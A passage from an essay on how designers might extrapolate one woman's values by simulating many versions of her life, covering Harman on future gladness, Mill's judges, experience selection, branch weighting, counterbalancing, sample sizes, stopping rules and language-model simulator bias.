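The mothers' gladness is weak evidence even before we hear from the childless Anas. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks when future gladness is a reason to act. It often seems to be one. Harman was deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. But a 14-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and be glad he existed, yet most of us think she should wait.

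The girl's later gladness needn't involve any mistake. Harman sets aside cases in which a drug or misleading evidence causes the gladness. Once she is a mother, the girl may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers the world with her son in it, and Harman finds this entirely reasonable. The same preference would not have been reasonable before she conceived him, because she had no child to love yet.

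Harman uses this to reject the principle that, roughly, you should prefer something now if you can expect to prefer it reasonably later, when you will be at least as well placed to judge. That principle would otherwise support a good deal of extrapolation. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. The truth stays the same, so you can treat a better-informed future self as an expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because you can come to love different people. Ana could therefore trust a family Ana about how tiring the first year was without adopting her preference for having had the child.

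The simulated mothers' gladness is weak evidence that parenthood was the better choice for Ana. Suppose that 95 per cent of them would be glad if it was the better choice, and 90 per cent if it was the worse one, because almost all of them love their children. Someone who began with even odds and heard from one glad mother should raise the probability that parenthood was better from 50 per cent to about 51. Hearing instead from one sorry mother should lower it to about 33 per cent, since she regrets becoming a parent despite loving her child. A hundred runs would give more evidence only if we knew the two percentages, and nobody knows them.

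Gladness on both paths also doesn't show that both choices are reasonable, though people sometimes say in such cases that you can't go wrong. Harman replies that the girl would be glad either way, but that it would still be unreasonable for her to have a baby now. So when both groups of Anas are glad, their gladness doesn't settle the choice, but Ana's health or savings still might.

The most informative result in the table may be the one in which the mothers are glad and the childless Anas are sorry. Harman considers a principle on which Ana should have a child in that case. None of Harman's examples refutes the principle, but they leave her worried about it. The childless Anas' regret seems to be stronger evidence than the mothers' gladness, because it can't come from love for a child they never had. But it may come from an idealised picture of one, so the machine should check what they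 think they missed.

Asking about "a child" instead of Mateo may not be enough to remove the effect of love, as another of Harman's examples shows. The parents of a deaf baby decide against a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. He grows up with interests, friends and strengths that his deafness helped to shape, and they are glad that they didn't choose otherwise. The same child would have existed either way, but they love the person he became. Harman still thinks they should have chosen the implant. She grants that this is controversial, and many advocates for deaf people reject it. Even someone who disagrees with her about deafness can accept that the parents' gladness doesn't settle whether they chose rightly.

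People can become attached to their own characters too. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime, becoming tougher and more respectful of authority, and coming to value both traits. She doesn't think this future approval is a good reason to join. A craft Ana who admires her own patience at the workbench is in the same position as Harman's imagined reservist.

### Questions that every branch can answer

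A fair comparison has to start with questions that mean the same thing to every Ana. Campbell asks how satisfying a life felt, moment by moment, to the person living it. He argues that judges who experienced the same lives from the inside should rank them in nearly the same way, because the satisfaction is part of the experience and the judges only have to notice it. He suggests that even a laboratory rat might manage this by pressing levers. Rosati's objection has little force here, since a judge doesn't need priorities of her own to report which of two lives felt better.

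But the question leaves out much of what Ana cares about. Campbell accepts that a person's most satisfying life might be one in which she became a serial killer, and that she might not want that life even if she knew how good it felt. Jackie's deceived years also count as satisfying while the deception lasts. Campbell offers satisfaction as a measure of how good a life is to experience, and leaves open how much that should matter.

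The machine could ask other plain questions, such as how often Ana was in pain, or whether she had someone to ring in the middle of the night. Asking whether her life was meaningful is riskier, because a craft Ana may take "meaningful" to mean doing good work, while a family Ana may take it to mean being needed. The designers could test the word by giving every Ana the same twenty descriptions of strangers' lives and asking her to sort them by how meaningful they seem. If the craft and family Anas sorted them very differently, the word would be no use for comparing their own lives.

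Each Ana's answer also has to reflect more than a preference for the life she has had. One way to check is to ask her about a life of the same kind that isn't hers. Suppose a mother in one run scores her own life with Mateo at 9, her life with Inês in another run at 7, and a life without children at 6. A childless Ana scores her own life at 7, another childless Ana's life at 5, and a life with a child at 6. Each prefers her own life to the other kind. But the mother also prefers the life with Inês to a childless one, by 7 to 6, and the childless Ana prefers motherhood to a childless life that isn't her own, by 6 to 5. With their own lives set aside, both would favour having a child. This compares scores only within each woman's own scale, so nobody has to decide whether the mothers feel things more strongly.

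The two groups would still disagree if the numbers were different. The designers would also have to average over many pairs of lives, since Inês's run may have gone badly for reasons that had nothing to do with Inês. The childless Ana would still be partly guessing about motherhood.

This check removes a woman's loyalty to her own child, friends and workshop, but not the values she acquired while living her life. A craft Ana asked about a stranger's life will probably still favour the stranger who makes violins. Removing those values as well would leave a judge who could report how each life felt but had no reason to choose one.

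## How to choose the experiences, their order and the number of runs

The values a simulated Ana acquires depend partly on what happens to her, which the designers control. They have to choose which experiences she has, in what order, and how many times to run her life.

### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A contented fool's opinion doesn't count against that of Socrates, because the fool has experienced only one of the two pleasures.

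By this test, designers who want to compare family with craft should give every Ana a proper experience of both. Many of the 100 Anas may not have had both. A family Ana who gave up her workshop at 31 is comparing twenty years of motherhood with what she remembers of her craft.

But experience alone isn't enough. Gibbs (1986) finds an earlier version of the test in Plato, who wanted judges with insight and reasoning as well as experience. Mill wanted judges who habitually observed themselves and could still enjoy both pleasures. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies in most young people if their work and company give them no chance to use it. He doesn't think people who then settle for lower pleasures have chosen them over higher ones, because they can no longer enjoy the higher ones.

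This makes the test hard to apply. If a family Ana goes back to the workshop at 50 and finds it dull, she may have lost the capacity to enjoy it or just changed her mind. Mill needs evidence of lost capacity besides the preference itself, or he could dismiss any judge who disagreed with him. The machine could check whether she can still tell a good joint from a bad one, and whether a year's practice brings the pleasure back.

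The test also assumes that somebody has already chosen the two things to compare. Ana could go to sea, join a convent, nurse the dying or spend a year in prison, and no machine could give her a proper experience of everything.

### Probable lives

The obvious rule is to give Ana the experiences she would probably have had. The runs then forecast her real future, so if a ranking appears in 40 of 100 runs, she has roughly a 40 per cent chance of reaching it.

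Researchers already build simulations this way. In *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025), each simulated person gets a random event every year, such as a layoff, a major illness or a chance to study, with probabilities that depend on the person's current state. A language model writes the person's response, which changes their state for the following year. The probabilities could come from surveys that follow the same people for decades. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that uses such data to generate a person's remaining life events from a given point. The model reproduces how events cluster between the ages of 25 and 30.

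But a probable life can be narrow. If Ana lives in a town without a music teacher, she will hardly ever pick up a violin in the simulation, and the designers may conclude that she doesn't care for music, treating her bad luck as part of her character. It also isn't clear what counts as probable once a powerful machine starts helping her, since the help is meant to change what happens to her.

Yudkowsky doesn't choose experiences by probability alone. He rejects the padded cell, which is nothing like the life a person would really lead. But he also thinks some social influences may not be worth extrapolating, and says the machine should not search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show. People do watch such shows, so improbability can't be his reason for leaving them out.

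### What Ana wants to learn from

The designers could ask Ana instead. She might want to know how raising a child or living abroad would change her, but not how a war would. She may also want to learn from an experience she wouldn't want to have, for example by hearing from a simulated Ana who recovered from cancer.

This rule gives Ana more say than the other rules do, but she can only ask for experiences she has heard of. People also avoid experiences that might correct their views. A man who despises immigrants is unlikely to ask for a simulated year living next door to some. Another man might ask for a life in which he stops inquiring early and stays content with false beliefs. If the designers give him the facts anyway, they are no longer following his wishes.

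### Experiences that could change the answer

When Ana faces a particular decision, the machine can save effort by concentrating on experiences that might change what she decides. If she is wondering whether to sign a ten-year lease on a workshop, she will learn more from a run in which she injures her hand than from one in which she changes her brand of coffee.

But without some limit, this rule favours whatever changes people most, including torture and heroin. Searching for the most influential television programme would also be close to what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

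The rule also distorts the results, although the designers can correct for that. Suppose one birth in ten has serious complications. After such a birth, 52 per cent of Anas put public service first, compared with 22 per cent of the others, so the overall share is 0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 22 = 25 per cent. If the designers want to know more about difficult births, they might include one in half of their 100 runs. Public service would then come first in 26 of those 50 runs and 11 of the other 50, or 37 per cent overall. The designers can recover the 25 per cent by weighting each group by its real frequency.

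### A deliberately varied set

Another approach is to cover as many kinds of life as possible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, did this with a *factorial* design. They invented 100 people, one for every combination of two genders, five regions of the world and ten personalities. Language models then role-played each person going through 11 life events, including childbirth and chronic illness.

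Ana's designers could simulate every combination of an easy or difficult birth, plenty of money or little, good or bad health, a helpful partner or none, and sociable or distant neighbours. That makes 32 combinations, or 96 runs if each is run three times. This is a good way to find causes, because difficult births would be equally common among rich and poor Anas. But half of the Anas would be in bad health, so the designers would again have to weight the runs to turn the raw shares into a forecast for the real Ana.

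They would also have to specify the variety themselves. *E2SIM* (2026), which simulates everyday behaviour over long periods, reports that asking a language model for realistic and diverse outputs doesn't stop it from repeating itself. And a design includes only the differences that somebody thought of, so if nobody lists music as a factor, Ana may still never pick up a violin.

It seems best to start with a varied set of experiences, because the designers don't yet know what matters to Ana. They can then simulate more of whatever turns out to make a difference, and use probabilities to interpret the shares. They still have to decide whether to exclude some experiences altogether.

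### The novel and the bliss machine

The essay that introduced galaxy Joe includes two hard cases. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and that he would then believe it had shown him a better way to live. In the other, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine gives their brains very strong reward signals, but of the same kind as those from travel, good food or love.

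Excluding falsehoods would not keep either case out of Ana's runs, because neither depends on a falsehood. It would be convenient to have a rule that excluded both without taking a view on egoism or bliss.

The designers might exclude influences that work whatever their content, such as a speaker who could convince people of anything. But the novel may work only because of what is in it, so this rule might not exclude it. The rule could, however, exclude parenthood, since a mother would have loved whichever child she had, and growing up in a particular town, since people become attached to whichever town they grow up in.

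A limit on the strength of the reward might exclude the bliss machine, but somebody would have to set the limit, and holding a newborn might exceed it. The designers also cannot exclude every experience that changes nearly all people in the same way, because that would exclude looking in Fred's two boxes.

Including every experience isn't neutral either, because the designers' choice to include a particular one can settle the question. Suppose all 100 simulated Anas try the bliss machine and none wants to leave. They would all rank bliss first, and a rule of acting on their agreement would favour putting the real Ana in the machine.

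Most people who would exclude the bliss machine probably think that Ana would lose something better, such as her friends or her work. That is the kind of value judgement the runs were supposed to inform. Yudkowsky's refusal to be guided by an addicted self is another. He discusses a similar problem with a proposal to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. Somebody has to decide that compassion is positive and hatred isn't, and he would rather extrapolate people's ability to make such decisions than make them himself.

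For Ana, this means asking her which influences she trusts. She is the right person to ask, but her answer is still a value judgement. She also can't leave the choice to a wiser version of herself without some idea of what "wiser" means. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented word, "flongy", which nobody could define by consulting a flongier self. But Ana could start with what she would mean by "wise" if she knew more and thought faster, then let the self who is wise in that sense improve the definition. Yudkowsky would track how far each round takes her from where she began.

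The designers can't avoid a value judgement, so they should make it openly and before they see the results. Yudkowsky uses the term *gerrymandering* for flipping through acceptable solutions to find one that suits you alone. He would allow programmers three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since log₂ 3 is about 1.6. Sixteen tries would be four bits. If a designer tried sixteen lists of experiences and kept the one that made most Anas love craft, the result would reflect the designer's values more than Ana's.

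The designers can also run Ana both with and without the novel. If the share of Anas who reach each view barely changes, they needn't settle whether the novel gives her insight or brainwashes her. If reading it turns half the Anas into egoists, they should show Ana both sets of results and explain what made the difference.

### How much each branch counts

The designers also have to set the *branch weights*, which determine how much each branch counts in the combined result. They could weight branches equally, by probability, or by how far Ana endorses them.

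| What determines the weights | Family first | Craft first | Public service first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each ranking occurs | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Equal weight for each ranking | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Whether Ana endorses how she reached it | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| How highly Ana scores that life at 30 | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Probability is the right basis for a forecast. If the designers drew the experiences at their natural frequencies, they can count the runs. Otherwise, they can correct for the difference, as they did with the difficult births. But a branch can be common for bad reasons. If most women in Ana's town give up their trades because nurseries are expensive, the high price will raise the weight of the family Anas.

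Equal weights protect rare branches. An Ana who discovers the violin in one of her four musical lives may have learned something important, and its rarity doesn't make it less true. But the weights depend on what we count as a branch. Counting each run equally gives 40, 35 and 25 again, while counting each ranking equally gives a third each. If we then split the craft Anas into furniture makers and violin makers, craft gets half the total. The weights may also never settle, because more runs keep producing rare rankings, and each new one would weigh as much as the 40 family Anas together.

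Endorsement can mean approving of how an Ana reached her values or approving of the values themselves. The third row uses the earlier example, in which Ana approved of how 30 family, 25 craft and 20 public-service Anas reached theirs. Dividing each number by 75 gives almost the original shares. The last row multiplies the number of runs by Ana's scores at age 30, which were 7 for family, 10 for craft and 0 for public service. Craft gets the largest share and the public-service Anas get no weight, so this method mostly returns the preferences Ana started with.

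Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting people's wishes by their wisdom and kindness, because to him it resembles disenfranchisement. The objection is weaker within one life, since no real citizen loses a vote. Ana may reasonably give more weight to a simulated Ana who thought carefully than to one who was exhausted. But the weighted result wouldn't be a forecast, because she may in fact become the exhausted Ana.

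### The order of events

Five experiences can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. If each run simulates twenty years, trying every order of ten experiences once would take about 73 million simulated years.

The designers don't need to try every order. If they choose orders at random, the accuracy of an estimated share depends on how many runs they make, not on how many orders exist. In the same way, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. But a random selection might, by chance, put the illness late in most of the runs.

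*Counterbalancing* prevents this. The designers choose a small set of orders in which every experience comes equally often in each position. Four experiences have 24 possible orders, but these four are enough:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | illness | move abroad | promotion |
| illness | promotion | child | move abroad |
| promotion | move abroad | illness | child |
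| move abroad | child | promotion | illness |

Ten orders are enough to arrange ten experiences so that each appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. The designers can then check whether it matters that a promotion follows an illness rather than a move. With 100 runs, they could run each order ten times.

A small set can miss effects that depend on a combination of experiences. For example, an illness might change Ana's priorities only if she already has a child and has recently moved away from her parents. Some orders are impossible, since she can't have a grandchild before she has a child. Ana is also older when the later experiences happen, so the designers may need to vary her age separately from the order.

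Counterbalancing reveals order dependence but doesn't remove it. Suppose family ranks first in 55 per cent of the runs where the child arrives before the illness, and in 25 per cent of those where the illness precedes the child. Averaged over the four orders, family ranks first in 40 per cent of runs. But if the child has an 80 per cent chance of arriving first, the forecast should be 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49 per cent. Ana should also see the separate figures of 55 and 25 per cent, particularly if she has just received a diagnosis.

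### How many runs

Suppose that family would come first in exactly 40 per cent of an endless series of runs. In a sample of 100, it will usually come first a few times more or less than 40. If *p* is the true share and *n* the number of independent runs, the *standard error*, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. About 95 per cent of such samples would give a share between 30 and 50 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

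The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If all 100 Anas live through the same simulated recession, their results may share an error that the formula doesn't include.

Family's five-point lead over craft is less certain than either share, because the lead has a standard error of about 8.6 points. If the true shares are 40, 35 and 25, a new set of 100 runs would put craft ahead of family about a quarter of the time. The designers would need about 1,150 runs for a five-point lead to be almost two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. So if the Anas vote only for their first choices, the winner could easily depend on sampling luck.

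Small samples can also miss rare branches. The chance of missing a branch with share *p* in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 5 per cent branch and 20 runs, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the branch at least once, and 299 runs for a 1 per cent branch. One sighting shows that the branch exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

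Unanimous results can also hide rare outcomes. Status came last in all 100 of Ana's runs, but if 3 per cent of her possible lives led her to rank it higher, a set of 100 runs would still include none of those lives about 5 per cent of the time. The designers can say that such lives are probably rare, but not that there are none.

*Stratified sampling* makes better use of a limited number of runs. The designers divide the possible lives into groups, or strata, and decide beforehand how many runs each will get. With 100 ordinary runs, they can expect about ten difficult births but may get only five. They could instead fix the number at ten, or raise it to 50 and correct the weights afterwards.

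With ten runs of difficult births, the estimated share of Anas who put public service first after such a birth would have a standard error of about 16 points. Using 50 runs would reduce it to about 7 points but leave only 50 runs for ordinary births, so the standard error for all lives would rise from about 4.2 points to about 5.3. The extra runs are worthwhile if Ana already knows that her birth is likely to be difficult, but not if she wants an overall forecast.

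### When to stop

The designers should decide on a *stopping rule* before they start, because if they look at the results as they arrive, they can easily stop when the results suit them. Suppose again that the true shares are 40 per cent for family and 35 for craft, and that one designer hopes craft will win. If he checks after every run and continues until craft is ahead, however many runs that takes, he will get the result he wants 35/40 of the time, or seven times out of eight.

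A fairer rule would depend on how precise the results are, not on which outcome is ahead. For example, the designers could stop once they know the family share to within about 5 points, which takes about 370 runs at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They could also require at least 59 runs, so that they would probably see any branch that occurs in 5 per cent of runs, and set a maximum in case the other conditions take too many runs to meet.

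Fewer runs are enough when the decision is easy. If the question is whether to warn Ana about a ruinous contract, and 95 of the first 100 simulated Anas regret signing it, it hardly matters whether the true share is 90 or 98 per cent. But if the machine can act only when 75 per cent of the runs agree, and craft has come out ahead of public service in 75 of the first 100, even a few hundred more runs may not show whether the true share is above or below the threshold.

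More runs take more computing power, and they may also do harm. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Ana might be conscious, in which case the designers would be creating people and making some of them seriously ill. A reader of the post by crazy88 and Muehlhauser quoted a passage from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* in which most civilisations are uneasy about switching off simulated people once they have served their purpose. Yudkowsky wants the models to be abstract enough that nobody is created by accident. If the designers can't be sure of that, they have a strong reason not to make another thousand runs just to reduce the standard error.

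### What more runs cannot fix

More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce the disagreement among the simulated Anas. Even after a million runs, Ana would still have three rankings to choose from.

More runs do not correct a biased simulator either; they only make its wrong estimate more precise. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a survey in which 40 per cent of real people would give a certain answer but 60 per cent of simulated people do. The range of plausible values is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and narrow enough to exclude the true figure with 18 or more. By the formula above, 100 answers would give a range of about 50 to 70 per cent, and 10,000 would give 59 to 61.

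Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers they use. They take similar questions that real people have already answered, and find how many simulated answers they can use before the resulting ranges miss the real figures too often. If that number is 15, they would use only 15 answers for a new question, and the wide range would reflect how little they can learn from the simulator. Ana's designers could do something similar with women whose lives researchers have followed for decades. However, this would test how well the simulator predicts groups of women, and the simulator might still be wrong about Ana.

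Current language models have biases that would matter here. Wang and colleagues gave their simulated people a personality questionnaire before and after each event. In studies of real people, conscientiousness falls after retirement, but all 11 models in the main comparison tended to raise it, so using several models would not have exposed the mistake. After childbirth, where conscientiousness should also fall, the typical model raised it in 33 per cent of the simulated people and lowered it in 22 per cent.

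The simulated people also responded too much alike. The spread of their changes was three to four times smaller than the human benchmark, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is coarse, and they measured personality rather than values. If Ana's simulator had the same fault, 90 of her 100 runs might agree on something that would divide her real possible lives much more evenly. A machine that acts when most runs agree could then make a choice it should have left to her.

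Simulating people without making them conscious may add a bias. Yudkowsky worried that this restriction could prevent the machine from predicting certain moral decisions, including people's decisions about which simulations count as conscious.

A poor choice of experiences is harder to detect than a biased simulator, because every run may be accurate. If the designers simulate only easy births, they may predict perfectly how Ana would respond to each one, but she will still learn nothing about the neonatal ward from 10,000 runs. Comparing the runs with real women's lives would reveal the omission only if some of those women had difficult births and someone examined their cases separately.
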